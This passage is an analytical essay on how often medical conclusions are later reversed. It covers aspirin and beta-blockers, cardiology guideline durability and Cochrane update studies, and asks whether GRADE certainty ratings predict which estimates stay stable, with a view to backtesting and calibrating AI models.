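The patients had changed in the meantime. Many of the older trials enrolled people before statins were common and when more of them smoked, so heart attacks were more frequent and there were more of them to prevent. Suppose aspirin prevents 12% of vascular events and causes 6 major bleeds per 1,000 people. In a population where 100 in 1,000 would otherwise have an event, it prevents 12 events, twice the number of bleeds. If better prevention brings the 100 down to 40, aspirin prevents about 5, and the bleeds now outnumber them. The relative effect is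 the same in both populations. (The numbers are invented, and events and bleeds aren't equally bad, but the mechanism is real.)

Changes in the patients are only part of the explanation. ASPREE, another of the 2018 trials, enrolled mostly people aged 70 and over, a group that earlier trials had largely left out. It found that aspirin did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease and increased major bleeding. For people of that age, the new evidence mostly filled a gap rather than overturning earlier findings, and anyone rating the earlier evidence should have marked it as indirect for them.

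This makes aspirin hard to score, because a backtest that labels it "overturned" and then checks whether the old rating was low will count a correct rating as a failure. Writing the claim down precisely before rating it avoids this error. The claim "Aspirin reduces vascular events by about a tenth in people like those in the trials" held up. The statement that was overturned, "Healthy people in their sixties should start taking aspirin", was a recommendation, which belongs on the other scale. If an evaluation stored only "aspirin for primary prevention", the two would be indistinguishable.

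Beta-blockers after a heart attack may turn out to be a similar case, though it is too early to say. *When Medicine Reverses Itself* reported that the drugs' long-claimed reduction in deaths might have been overstated, while guidelines still recommended them indefinitely. The classic trials were run before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries. Since 2024, several large trials have tested the drugs again in patients whose hearts still pump normally or nearly so, and their results conflict. REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT found no reduction in deaths or further heart problems, while a combined analysis of two Scandinavian trials, BETAMI and DANBLOCK, found a modest reduction. A researcher listing reversals after REDUCE-AMI might have included beta-blockers, then had reason to remove them a year later. Until the trials agree, a test set should probably leave the practice unlabeled.

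## How often do well-supported conclusions later change?

Conclusions with the strongest support seldom change at the next revision. Cardiology panels later weakened or reversed about 4% of strong recommendations backed by several randomized trials. In reviews published by Cochrane, an international organization that pools trial results and updates them, 2 of 29 high-certainty results changed direction or statistical significance when new data arrived. Both figures come from studies that followed rated conclusions over time, so they include conclusions that didn't change as well as those that did. But the samples are small, and many of the changes counted are not medical reversals.

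### Strong recommendations in cardiology

The joint guidelines of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association use the scale on which pentoxifylline was rated Class I with level B evidence. Class I means doctors should give the treatment or do the procedure. The evidence levels, from strongest to weakest, are A (several randomized trials), B (one trial or observational data) and C (expert opinion).

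Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared 11 of these guidelines, published between 1998 and 2007, with their next versions, published between 2006 and 2013. Four reviewers collected all 619 class I recommendations from the older versions and looked for a counterpart to each in the newer ones. The recommendations were all equally strong, but the evidence supporting them varied.

The newer guidelines kept 495 of the 619 recommendations (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). According to Shah in *Durability of cardiology practice guidelines varies with level of evidence*, the level of evidence was available for 448 of them.

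| Support for the recommendation | Share kept (95% confidence interval) | Odds of not being kept, compared with several trials (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 90.5% (83.2–95.3%) | 1 |
| One trial or observational data | 81.0% (74.8–86.3%) | 3.49 (1.45–8.41) |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% (65.8–80.5%) | 3.14 (1.69–5.85) |

The odds ratios in the last column adjust for large differences between guidelines. One guideline kept only 15.4% of its class I recommendations and another kept 94.1%. Recommendations based on opinion look less durable than those based on one trial or observational data before this adjustment, but afterwards the two odds ratios are close and their intervals overlap almost completely. The study therefore supports distinguishing recommendations based on several trials from those with weaker evidence, but it gives little reason to separate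 opinion from a single trial or observational data.

An omission is hard to interpret because a panel may drop a recommendation when it no longer believes it, when the advice has become too obvious to print, or when another guideline now covers the topic. NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors, reports that panels omitted 5.7% of recommendations backed by several trials and downgraded or reversed 3.8%. Those percentages are consistent with 6 and 4 recommendations out of 105. If 4 of 105 were downgraded or reversed, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 9%.

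Even the 3.8% is probably too high as an estimate of medical reversals, because it includes recommendations that only went from "should" to something milder. But it covers only one revision, and a recommendation kept in that revision can still be reversed in the next.

Shah reports that omissions were most common among recommendations based on expert opinion, and downgrades among those based on one trial or observational data. So opinion-based advice tended to disappear from the guidelines without a panel contradicting it. This fits with what Gholami and colleagues suspect, that researchers rarely test such advice in good trials. A backtest therefore has no clear outcome to score for many of the weakest recommendations.

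### When advice changes and the evidence doesn't

New research seems to have caused few of the cardiology downgrades, according to supplementary analyses described by Penn Today, the news site of Neuman's university. Many may have come from changes in how experts interpreted existing research. This result is tentative because Neuman and colleagues didn't design the study to find the reasons for downgrades. It matters for certainty ratings because a rating can indicate that new trials may change an estimate, but can't be expected to predict that the next panel will read the same trials more skeptically.

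*Efficiency based updating of evidence based surgical guidelines* describes how a panel returned to 13 questions from a 2011 guideline on minimally invasive surgery. The recommendation changed for 11 questions, but the conclusion about the evidence changed for only 2 of them. For another 6, the panel mostly interpreted the evidence more firmly or had more experience with the technique. For the other 3, a larger body of evidence led to new advice without altering the conclusion. The 2011 panel had often relied on authority because the techniques were new and surgeons wanted guidance. Almost all the evidence was still very low certainty at the update, even though the panel used only randomized trials and systematic reviews.

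Advice can also stay the same when it ought to change. A commentary from the American College of Cardiology calls the finding of Neuman and colleagues "somewhat obvious", since a panel is unlikely to reverse a recommendation backed by several trials without several more. Someone has to run those trials, and a panel has to accept them, before the advice changes. Gholami and colleagues cite research finding that specialist societies' guidelines were more likely than journal editorials to keep recommending practices despite new evidence. The 90.5% is therefore the share of recommendations that panels kept, some of which may have been wrong.

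Few guidelines are suitable for this kind of follow-up. *Updated recommendations* tried a similar comparison with guidelines from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England's health service. Of 166 current guidelines, only 21 were updates, and the researchers could use nine of those. They dropped four because the update didn't record what had happened to each recommendation. The median time between versions was 7.2 years.

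Recommendations backed by several trials are also a small minority in cardiology. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with nearly 11,000 recommendations. Only 14.1% of the recommendations had level A support, while 46.0% rested on expert opinion, and the level A share stayed about the same over the 12 years. If the results from the older guidelines still apply, about one recommendation in seven belongs to the group least likely to change.

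### Single trials, 12 to 17 years later

Ruchon, Grad and colleagues (2022) counted 35 reversals among 408 primary-care trials in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, the journal version of Ruchon's thesis, which had counted one fewer. That is 9% (interval 6% to 12%) over 12 to 17 years. In 18 cases a treatment that had looked better turned out not to be, and in the other 17 a treatment that had looked no better turned out to be superior. Even the 18 aren't necessarily medical reversals, because a single positive trial doesn't make a treatment an established practice.

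The article reports no association between reversal and level of evidence. The thesis had named level of evidence as one of its best predictors of reversal, but the association was the opposite of what would be expected. Taken at face value, Ruchon's data show that better-rated trials were more likely to be reversed. Later evidence reversed 33 of the 349 trials with the higher levels (9.5%) and 1 of the 35 with a lower level (2.9%).

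The lower reversal rate among lower-rated trials could easily be due to chance. At the overall rate of 9%, about three reversals would be expected among 35 trials, and there is a one-in-six chance of seeing one or none. The thesis's regression gives the lower-rated trials 0.20 times the odds of reversal, with an interval from 0.025 to 1.61, so the data are compatible with both much lower odds and odds 60% higher. An association as large as the one Neuman and colleagues found in guidelines lies outside that interval, but the two studies define both support and change differently.

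The regression also estimated 13 coefficients from 34 reversals, though a common rule of thumb, about ten events per coefficient, would have allowed only three or four. At least one estimate looks implausible as a result. Trials from 2005 had about nine times the odds of reversal of trials from 2002, even though later researchers had had less time to contradict them. Ruchon thinks this was probably chance, which could also explain the result for level of evidence.

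A larger problem is that "not reversed" included trials that nobody had followed up. Ruchon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these from confirmed findings. The 9% is therefore the share of all trials that later research contradicted, and the share among properly tested trials must be higher.

### Famous studies and their successors

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) compared 49 studies of treatments from 1990 to 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times, with research that was of similar or larger size or better controlled. Of the 49 studies, 45 had claimed that a treatment worked. Later research replicated 20 of these claims, contradicted 7 and found clearly weaker effects for another 7. The remaining 11 were largely untested, and the paper counts them separately.

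"Contradicted" meant that later research showed the treatment was ineffective. "Weaker" usually meant that the later reduction in relative risk was at most half the original one, even if the confidence intervals overlapped. It could also mean that the benefit was brief or applied to fewer patients than first thought. Of the 45 claims, 14 (31%) fell into one of these two categories. Excluding the unchallenged claims raises the share to 14 of 34 (41%).

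Five of the six nonrandomized studies were contradicted or had found stronger effects than later research did, compared with nine of the 39 randomized trials. The six included the Nurses' Health Study's 1991 paper on hormones and heart disease, with 48,470 women, and two large studies of vitamin E. They also included a report on nine patients who inhaled nitric oxide for severe lung failure.

This comparison roughly tests GRADE's higher starting level for randomized evidence. The result supports that higher level, although the exact intervals for the two shares are wide, at 36% to nearly 100% for the nonrandomized studies and 11% to 39% for the trials. It doesn't show that 23% of high-certainty conclusions fail, because the trials whose findings were later contradicted or found to be exaggerated were smaller than the others, and a GRADE rater would have marked many small trials down for imprecision.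 The comparison also counts contradicted and exaggerated findings together, so it can't give a separate reversal rate for either design.

Famous studies may be unusual because they attract challenges, so Ioannidis matched each of the 49 with a less-cited article of the same design from the same journal and year. Among the 38 matched articles with positive findings, later research contradicted 2 and found weaker effects for 8. The combined share, 26%, is similar to the 31% among the famous studies, but outright contradictions were rarer.

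### Cochrane reviews before GRADE

Pooled reviews are a closer test of GRADE ratings than single trials. Cochrane keeps the old version of a review when a team updates it, so researchers can compare the two.

*Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the conclusions of 362 reviews that appeared in both the 1998 and 2002 editions of Cochrane's database. Two investigators read each pair of conclusions and decided whether the meaning had changed. Review teams had updated 254 of the reviews, and the conclusions had changed in 23 of those (9%).

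The rate also depends on which reviews are counted. Only 137 of the updated reviews had gained new studies, and all 23 changes were among them, so conclusions changed within four years in about 17% of reviews with new evidence. None of these reviews had a GRADE rating, so the study gives a background rate but can't show whether high-certainty conclusions changed less often than low-certainty ones.

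A conclusion could also change because the evidence for a treatment had grown stronger. In one review, the original significant result came from a single small trial. A second trial confirmed it, and the review team made its conclusion firmer. French and colleagues counted this as a change even though it didn't overturn the earlier result, and certainty ratings would have predicted it well.

### Do low ratings change more often than high ones?

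*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared Cochrane reviews that had GRADE ratings both before and after an update, covering January 2016 to May 2021. An early version of the paper, *Empirical evaluation of fundamental principles*, reports starting with 3,323 reviews, of which 207 had usable ratings in both versions of the review. The sample is therefore a small, selected part of Cochrane's output, and it excludes every question whose review had not been updated.

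This study measured changes in the evidence rating, which don't directly show whether the treatments worked. Evidence first rated low or very low had 2.1 times the odds of a later rating change compared with evidence first rated moderate or high (interval 1.19 to 4.12). Some of this difference is expected, because having too few patients is a common reason for a low rating, and new trials add patients.

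The same paper compared effect sizes in 192 pairs of reviews by dividing one version's odds ratio by the other's. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event with and without treatment, and the result of the division is 1 if the estimate hasn't changed. The average result was 1.02 both when certainty rose from the lower two levels to the upper two and when it fell. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that low-certainty evidence didn't systematically exaggerate or understate effects. However, the interval for falling ratings ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so there could still be a large bias. An average near 1 can also occur when large changes in opposite directions cancel out.

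A 2024 follow-up, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, is the most direct evidence on high ratings. It took 150 Cochrane reviews of randomized trials that had gained new data over the same period and sorted them by their original GRADE rating for the primary outcome. The researchers then checked whether the direction of the effect or its statistical significance had changed. The original raters had published their grades before the update, so hindsight could not have influenced them. (Experiments that hide later trials from new raters are a separate test.)

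The counts of changed reviews below follow from the published percentages, and the intervals are exact binomial ones.

| Original rating | Reviews | Same direction and significance | Changed | 95% interval for share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% | 2 | 1–23% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% | 11 | 13–40% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% | 17 | 22–51% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% | 7 | 11–45% |

Of the 29 high-certainty reviews, 2 had conclusions that later changed, a rate of 6.9% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 22.8%. The upper end is the underlying rate at which two or fewer changes in 29 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which two or more would. The data are therefore consistent both with high-certainty conclusions almost never changing and with more than a fifth of them changing. A developer who trains a model to be confident in these conclusions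 would want to know which is closer to the truth.

Reviews rated high certainty still changed less often than the rest. Across the three lower levels, 35 of 121 reviews changed (29%), and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The evidence for a gap between high and moderate alone is weaker, since Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07. Stability did not rise steadily with certainty among the three lower levels. Reviews rated very low were about as stable as those rated moderate, and both were more stable than those rated low.

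Neuman and colleagues found a similar pattern in guidelines. In both studies, the best-supported group was clearly the most stable, while the differences among the other groups were small or in the wrong order. If that pattern is real, a reward that separates moderate from low certainty would train a model to make a distinction that has little bearing on whether a result keeps its direction and significance. However, the review study had only 28 to 48 reviews per level, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

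### Changes in the size of the effect

Direction and significance are crude measures, and the results look slightly different when measured by effect size. In the high-certainty reviews, the mean ratio of odds ratios was 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.02, so the estimates did not drift systematically. Regardless of direction, the median shift was a factor of 1.06, and the middle half of the reviews shifted by factors between 1.01 and 1.15. Across the lower certainty ratings, the median shifts ranged from 1.12 to 1.33.

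*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* also groups the reviews by how many of four kinds of limitation the raters had recorded: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency and indirectness.

| Limitations recorded | Same direction and significance | Median shift in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 1.05-fold |
| One | 74.5% | 1.11-fold |
| Two | 68.2% | 1.25-fold |
| Three | 61.5% | 1.24-fold |

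Stability falls at every step as the number of limitations increases, which it doesn't do across the four GRADE levels. The number of limitations and the final rating are closely related but not identical, because one very serious problem can lower the rating as much as two ordinary ones. Several separate weaknesses may be worse for a result than one severe weakness, or the more consistent pattern may be due to chance. The drop from no limitations to one is again the largest for direction and significance.

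The definition of stability can also change the apparent pattern. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues studied 150 pairs of Cochrane analyses in *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects estimates?* and called an estimate stable if it stayed within 10% of its earlier value. By this definition, the chance of stability fell roughly linearly, by about 20% with each drop in the certainty rating. With a stricter margin of 5%, the linear trend was less clear, but 53% of high-certainty estimates stayed within the margin, compared with 25% of the others.

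The four GRADE levels may therefore indicate how precisely an effect is known, even if the lower three do little to predict whether it will remain significant. This fits GRADE's purpose of rating how close an estimate is to the true effect, but it is less useful for predicting reversals. Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that stable estimates are more likely to be true, which is a safer assumption for randomized trials than for observational studies.

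### How much could the new trials have changed?

Part of the stability in these studies arises because an updated review pools the new trials with the old ones, so the two versions being compared share data.

The simplest kind of pooling weights each result by one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of imprecision. For the high-certainty reviews, the median standard error after the update was 0.87 times the original. Squaring 0.87 gives about 0.76, so in a typical update the old trials would have had about 76% of the weight and the new trials 24%.

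Suppose the old trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, a moderate benefit, and the new trials found no effect, an odds ratio of 1. Reviewers pool odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, so the updated log odds ratio is 0.76 times the logarithm of 0.80, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.845. That is 1.06 times the original, the same as the median shift among the high-certainty reviews.

The example shows that a pooled estimate can look very stable even when the latest trials' results contradict the earlier ones. It uses the simplest method and treats one median review as typical. It doesn't show that the new trials in those 29 reviews found nothing. A sharper test would compare the original estimate with the results of the new trials alone.

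The same arithmetic affects the comparison between ratings. In the lower-rated groups, the median standard error fell to between 0.78 and 0.86 of its original value, so the new trials would have carried roughly 26% to 39% of the weight, and the estimates could change more. Some of the advantage of high certainty therefore comes from already having a lot of data, which is a real strength but doesn't prove that the earlier answer was right.

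### A changed estimate is not an overturned practice

Changes in statistical significance are attractive for a backtest because researchers can count them automatically, but they often don't reflect what matters to a doctor. The following examples are invented. An odds ratio below 1 favors the treatment, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Original result | Updated result | Direction or significance changed? | Practice overturned? |
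|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (0.65–0.98) | 0.84 (0.70–1.01) | Yes | No, the estimate has hardly moved |
| 0.60 (0.45–0.80) | 0.92 (0.86–0.99) | No | Perhaps, if the small remaining benefit isn't worth the harms |
| 0.70 (0.52–0.94) | 1.05 (0.95–1.16) | Yes | Probably, if doctors were using the treatment |
| 0.90 (0.40–2.00) | 0.95 (0.50–1.80) | No | No, there was never a clear benefit |

Real reviews show the same mismatch. French and colleagues had usable numbers for 119 reviews with new studies. The significance of the main result changed in 11 reviews and the conclusion changed in 14, but only 4 reviews had both changes. Most of the other changed conclusions concerned an outcome other than the primary one, such as a side effect or a secondary benefit. A backtest that tracked only the primary outcome would have missed them.

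The gap is even wider in Jaidee, Moher and Laopaiboon (2010), *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results of Cochrane Pregnancy and Childbirth Reviews*. Of 76 reviews that gained new trials, 54 had a numerical change in the main result, with a median change of 18.2% in effect size. Ten results gained or lost statistical significance, and five changed direction. Yet only two of the 54 reviews had a revised conclusion, and neither was among the five that changed direction. Presumably those five estimates were close to no effect both before and after the update, so the change in direction meant little.

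The 2 changes in statistical significance among 29 high-certainty reviews are not necessarily medical reversals. A change from significant to nonsignificant might undermine a practice, while a change in the other direction would support one. A review's result also doesn't establish that doctors used the treatment. The 29 reviews could therefore include two medical reversals, one or none. They could also include more than two if a benefit remained statistically significant but became too small to justify the harms.

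Aspirin is the opposite case, since a study of estimates would call it stable while a study of guidelines would record a withdrawn recommendation.

### Stable because it was vague

The last row of the invented table may help to explain why very-low-certainty reviews looked as stable as moderate ones. An interval from 0.40 to 2.00 is consistent with a treatment that cuts the odds of an event by more than half or one that doubles them. If a few small trials narrow it to 0.50 to 1.80, the result is still nonsignificant, so the review counts as unchanged even though the trials haven't shown whether the treatment works.

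Evidence with very low ratings is often imprecise, so it probably includes many results like this. The published summary of the 150 reviews doesn't separate results that were originally significant from those that weren't, so this explanation is still a guess. Separating them would be a simple improvement. A stable significant result would mean that a claimed benefit survived, while a stable nonsignificant result could mean either that the treatment has little effect or that the trials were too small to detect one.

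When inconclusive results change, they often change in the treatment's favor. Of the ten changes in significance that Jaidee and colleagues found, eight went from nonsignificant to significant. In the reviews that French and colleagues examined, six of eleven did. A backtest that labels all of these changes "overturned" would mix treatments that failed with treatments that had only been tested in too few patients to show a benefit.

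Ruchon and colleagues give an example from the treatment of sore throats. In 2003, a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in 184 children found no clinically important effect on how soon pain relief began. In 2009, a review of eight trials found that pain relief began 6.3 hours earlier on average with steroids. A model that had learned from the first trial to answer "dexamethasone doesn't help" would have been wrong, though no established practice had failed. It could have avoided the error by answering that one trial found no clear benefit and that a modest one remained possible.

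## Do certainty ratings predict change when the raters cannot see later trials?

Certainty ratings predict change only slightly better than chance when the raters cannot see later trials. In the closest thing to a backtest, Gartlehner and colleagues showed reviewers earlier stages of the evidence on 50 questions and compared their ratings with what later happened to the estimates. The design probably made low ratings look worse than they are. But the ratings that Cochrane teams published before updating their reviews, which come from a differently selected sample, predict change only a little better.

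### Winding the evidence back

Gartlehner and colleagues used 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reviews from 2010 onward. Each pooled more than eight randomized trials, and the review teams had rated each one high certainty. An investigator who took no part in the new rating pooled the trials in order of publication, for example the first four, then the first six. Selected stages became 160 separate documents, so a typical question appeared about three times with different amounts of evidence.

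Each document described the question and the trials, and included Cochrane's judgment of each trial's risk of bias, the pooled estimate at that stage, and statistical checks for unpublished results. The raters were thirteen professional reviewers from the United States, Canada and Austria. Two of them rated each document independently, without seeing the final result, and settled disagreements by discussion or with a senior researcher's help. They used a version of GRADE adapted for American government reviews, which calls the lowest level "insufficient" instead of "very low".

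An early estimate counted as stable if it agreed with the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size. A trivial change in significance, such as a p-value moving from 0.041 to 0.059, didn't make it unstable. The experiment's three definitions of stability differed only in how large a change in size they allowed, and the first was the strictest. For a sense of scale, a later protocol with the same rule for p-values, *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews*, counts an answer as different if the relative risk changes by more than 25 percentage points or, for outcomes such as pain scores, if the result changes by more than 0.20 standard deviations.

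### What people expect a rating to mean

GRADE attaches no numbers to its certainty levels, so the researchers needed to know what each level meant before they could judge whether the ratings were accurate. Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015), in *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, asked 244 people who write or use systematic reviews for the minimum chance that an estimate with each rating would not change substantially as new studies appeared. The average answers were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low. The survey preset very low at 0%.

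In the experiment, each of these minimums became the bottom of a range that ended just below the next level's minimum. Evidence rated low was therefore supposed to stay stable 34% to 60% of the time, and evidence rated very low at most 33% of the time.

That step is questionable. A respondent could say that a low-rated estimate has at least a 34% chance of holding up and still believe the chance is above 60%. Respondents didn't choose the range for very low evidence either. The survey set its bottom, and their answers about low evidence set its top. If the survey answers are minimums, a rating fails the test only if its estimates held up less often than its minimum.

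### What the raters got right and wrong

The raters gave 17 documents a high rating, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 insufficient. Among the documents rated high, 71% of estimates were stable under the strictest definition and 76% under each of the others, below the expected minimum of 86%. Stability among those rated moderate was within the expected range. Among those rated insufficient, 54% of estimates were stable under the strictest definition (95% confidence interval 33% to 74%), compared with an expected maximum of 33%. Under the two looser definitions, the whole confidence interval was above that maximum.

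The shortfall among high ratings is weak evidence because it depends on very few documents: the percentages correspond to 12 or 13 stable estimates out of 17. If the true rate were exactly 86%, chance would produce 12 or fewer about 8% of the time and 13 or fewer about 21% of the time. The excess stability among the lowest ratings is harder to attribute to chance, but the expected figure for those ratings has the least support.

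Gartlehner and colleagues then measured the ratings' calibration and discrimination. Ratings are calibrated if, for example, about 86% of the estimates given an 86% chance of staying stable do stay stable. They discriminate if estimates that stay stable tend to have higher ratings than those that don't. A rater can have one property without the other. If 70% of all estimates in a field hold up, a rater who gives each estimate a 70% chance has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

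They measured discrimination with the C-index, the probability that a randomly chosen stable estimate had a higher rating than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting half. The C-index was 0.57 under the strictest definition and 0.56 and 0.58 under the other two. The intervals ran from about 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.66 or 0.67.

Calibration was also poor. Each expected value was a range, so the researchers tested the lower end, middle and upper end under each of the three definitions. Eight of the nine tests showed a significant mismatch. The researchers then looked for the most favorable values within the ranges, which were 86%, 71%, 60% and 33% for the grades from high to insufficient. With those values, calibration was satisfactory under two of the definitions.

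They chose the numbers after seeing the results, so this is a correction rather than a successful prediction. It also doesn't change the C-index, which depends only on the order of the ratings. A developer who finds that "low certainty" estimates hold up 60% of the time can attach that number to the label, but the label will be no better at predicting which estimates will fail.

### How far the design explains the result

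The researchers wanted a trustworthy endpoint, so they used only bodies of evidence that ended with a high rating. This left out questions on which trials kept disagreeing or were too few to settle the matter, including reversals whose later trials were not good enough to give a firm answer. The pentoxifylline evidence, for example, could not have qualified, because after nine trials the American college still rated the evidence for its new position low.

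This selection makes early low ratings look too pessimistic. Suppose 100 questions have low ratings at an early stage. Forty of them go on to earn a high rating, and 28 of those 40 early estimates (70%) turn out to be stable. The other 60 questions remain disputed, and only 24 of their estimates (40%) are stable. The true stability of low-rated estimates is then 52%, but a study restricted to questions that ended well would report 70%. (The numbers are invented.)

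Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low and insufficient ratings appeared too strict. A conference summary by Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues, *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, described the ratings as too low in general. Given the selection, the data can't establish that. The researchers had no obvious reason to judge GRADE harshly, since two of them belonged to its working group and three had helped write the guidance that the raters followed.

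Selection can't explain the shortfall among high ratings, though, because it should have made those estimates look more stable too. It probably lowered the C-index, since many of the excluded questions would have combined a low early rating with an unstable estimate. Using only randomized trials probably lowered it further, because GRADE's largest built-in distinction, between trials and observational studies, could not help separate stable estimates from unstable ones. That restriction also made the observational evidence on hormone therapy ineligible for the 50.

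Six of the 13 raters had used GRADE for no more than five reviews, and only three had used it for more than 20, although all of them took part in a training exercise and had written guidance. The investigator who prepared the documents had aimed for about 40 documents at each certainty level, but the raters put only 17 at the top level and 24 at the bottom, leaving 119 in the middle. Inexperienced raters may avoid extreme ratings, or the investigator may have misjudged the boundaries between levels.

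The raters barely beat chance, even though other features of the design should have helped them. The documents described the treatments, so a rater who knew the field might have remembered how later trials came out. The risk-of-bias judgments came from Cochrane teams who had seen all the trials. The final estimate also included the early trials, so, as with the Cochrane updates, early estimates based on a lot of data could not change as much.

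### Was the final estimate a safe benchmark?

The experiment treated the final high-certainty estimate as the truth. Some of the same researchers later tested that assumption in *Increased Risks for Random Errors are Common* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2019). They examined 100 Cochrane reviews with a high-certainty result for a yes-or-no outcome, such as death. They used trial sequential analysis, which checks whether a pooled result has enough data behind it, given that reviewers reanalyze the data each time a trial arrives. By this standard, 38% of the results had an increased risk of being false positives or false negatives (interval 28% to 47%). The figure was 47% for results about harms and 12% for results about benefits.

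The 38 results have an increased risk of error, but most may well be right. The 50 benchmarks in the blinded experiment each had more than eight trials, which may have made them more reliable than a randomly chosen high-certainty result, but some were probably still unreliable. When a benchmark is wrong by chance, an accurate early estimate can be counted as unstable and an inaccurate one as stable. This noise pushes the C-index toward 0.5.

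*Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, a conference summary of the same work by Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues, gives two possible reasons why high ratings predicted stability less well than expected. Raters might not be following GRADE's rules, or the rules might take too little account of chance. When the researchers rated the affected results again, 74% should not have had a high rating under the existing rules. The other 26% met the rules but had too little data by the stricter standard. Most of the problem therefore seems to be how teams apply the rules, with small absolute effects and low numbers of events as the main warning signs.

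### Working out the C-index for the Cochrane updates

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* followed 150 Cochrane reviews through an update, and its title seems to contradict the blinded experiment. The paper reported no C-index, but its published percentages are enough to calculate one. The table gives the counts and compares them with the most favorable expected values from the blinded experiment.

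| Original rating | Stable | Changed | Expected stable | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27 | 2 | 24.9 (86%) | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 34 | 11 | 32.0 (71%) | 0.5 |
| Low | 31 | 17 | 28.8 (60%) | 0.4 |
| Very low | 21 | 7 | 9.2 (33%) | 22.3 |

There are 113 stable reviews and 37 changed ones, which makes 113 × 37 = 4,181 possible pairs of one stable and one changed review. The calculation counts the pairs in which the stable review had the higher rating:

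- Each of the 27 stable reviews with a high rating beats the 35 changed reviews with lower ratings, which gives 945 pairs.
- Each of the 34 with a moderate rating beats 24 changed reviews, which gives 816.
- Each of the 31 with a low rating beats 7, which gives 217.

In total, 1,978 pairs are in the right order. In another 1,102 pairs, the two reviews have the same rating (27 × 2 + 34 × 11 + 31 × 17 + 21 × 7), so each counts as half. The remaining 1,101 are in the wrong order. The C-index is (1,978 + 551) / 4,181, or 0.60. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.70, which includes all three values from the blinded experiment.

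So the two studies largely agree on how well the whole scale discriminates. The Cochrane study's conclusion about high-certainty evidence concerns only the top row, where results were stable in 93% of 29 reviews. In the blinded experiment, results were stable in 71% to 76% of 17 high-certainty documents, depending on the definition of stability. With samples this small, the difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.08 for the strictest definition and 0.17 for the others). The blinded experiment also counted large changes in effect size as instability, which the Cochrane figure ignores.

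Almost all the discrimination in the Cochrane data comes from the top rating. Merging the three levels below high into one reduces the C-index only from 0.60 to 0.59. Among the 121 reviews rated below high, the C-index is 0.52.

The last column of the table measures calibration. For each level, it takes the difference between the observed and expected numbers of stable reviews, squares it, and divides by the variance expected from chance. At the very low level, this gives (21 − 9.24)² / (28 × 0.33 × 0.67), or 22.3. The four values add up to 24.4, and chance would produce a total above 9.5 only 5% of the time. The other three levels fit well, with a total of 2.1.

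The blinded experiment included only questions that ended with a high rating, but that can't fully explain why evidence rated very low looked more stable than expected. The Cochrane reviews did not have to end with a high rating, and 75% of those with very low ratings were still stable. Part of the reason may be that imprecise results easily stay nonsignificant. It was probably also unreasonable to expect only 33% to be stable, since a very low rating only warns that an estimate may be wrong.

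### Nearly every changed conclusion had a warning, and so did most stable ones

Of the 37 Cochrane conclusions that changed, 35 (95%) had a rating below high, but so did 86 of the 113 stable conclusions (76%). Reporting only the first figure would make a rating below high look like a better predictor of change than it was.

A high rating is far more informative about the chance of change than a lower one. Across all 150 reviews, that chance was 25%. It was 7% among reviews rated high and 29% (35 of 121) among those rated below high, which is four percentage points above the overall figure.

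Treating only low and very low ratings as a warning splits the conclusions more evenly. This narrower warning covers 24 of the 37 changed conclusions (65%) and 52 of the 113 stable ones (46%). The chance of change is 32% with the warning and 18% without it. This makes the narrower warning more useful, but it misses about a third of the changes.

Most medical evidence is also rated below high. *High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions* (2016) examined Cochrane reviews published from January 2013 to June 2014 and found that high-quality evidence was uncommon. In the blinded experiment, raters scored 143 of the 160 documents (89%) below high, although all of them came from bodies of evidence that Cochrane later rated high.

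### Do raters agree with each other?

A rating can't predict much if it depends on who happens to give it. In the blinded experiment, agreement between the two raters of a document was 0.56 (interval 0.40 to 0.68) on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Other studies have produced anything from near-random to fairly good agreement:

| Study | Raters and material | Agreement on overall certainty |
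|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 10 students and 15 GRADE Working Group members, 16 outcomes | 0.66 and 0.72 |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 13 reviewers, 160 documents | 0.56 |
| Hartling and colleagues | Pairs from a team of four, three reviews | 0.44, 0.18, and one review with 58% identical ratings |
| Minozzi and colleagues | 13 assessors, four network meta-analyses | 0.49 to 0.70 |

These studies used different statistics, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, report the results most favorable to GRADE. Their raters recorded a first impression of each outcome before applying GRADE. Agreement was about 0.3 on those impressions and more than doubled when the raters followed the GRADE steps. It rose further with more raters, to 0.74–0.80 with three and 0.79–0.84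 with four. It did not improve when pairs of raters discussed their ratings and settled on one.

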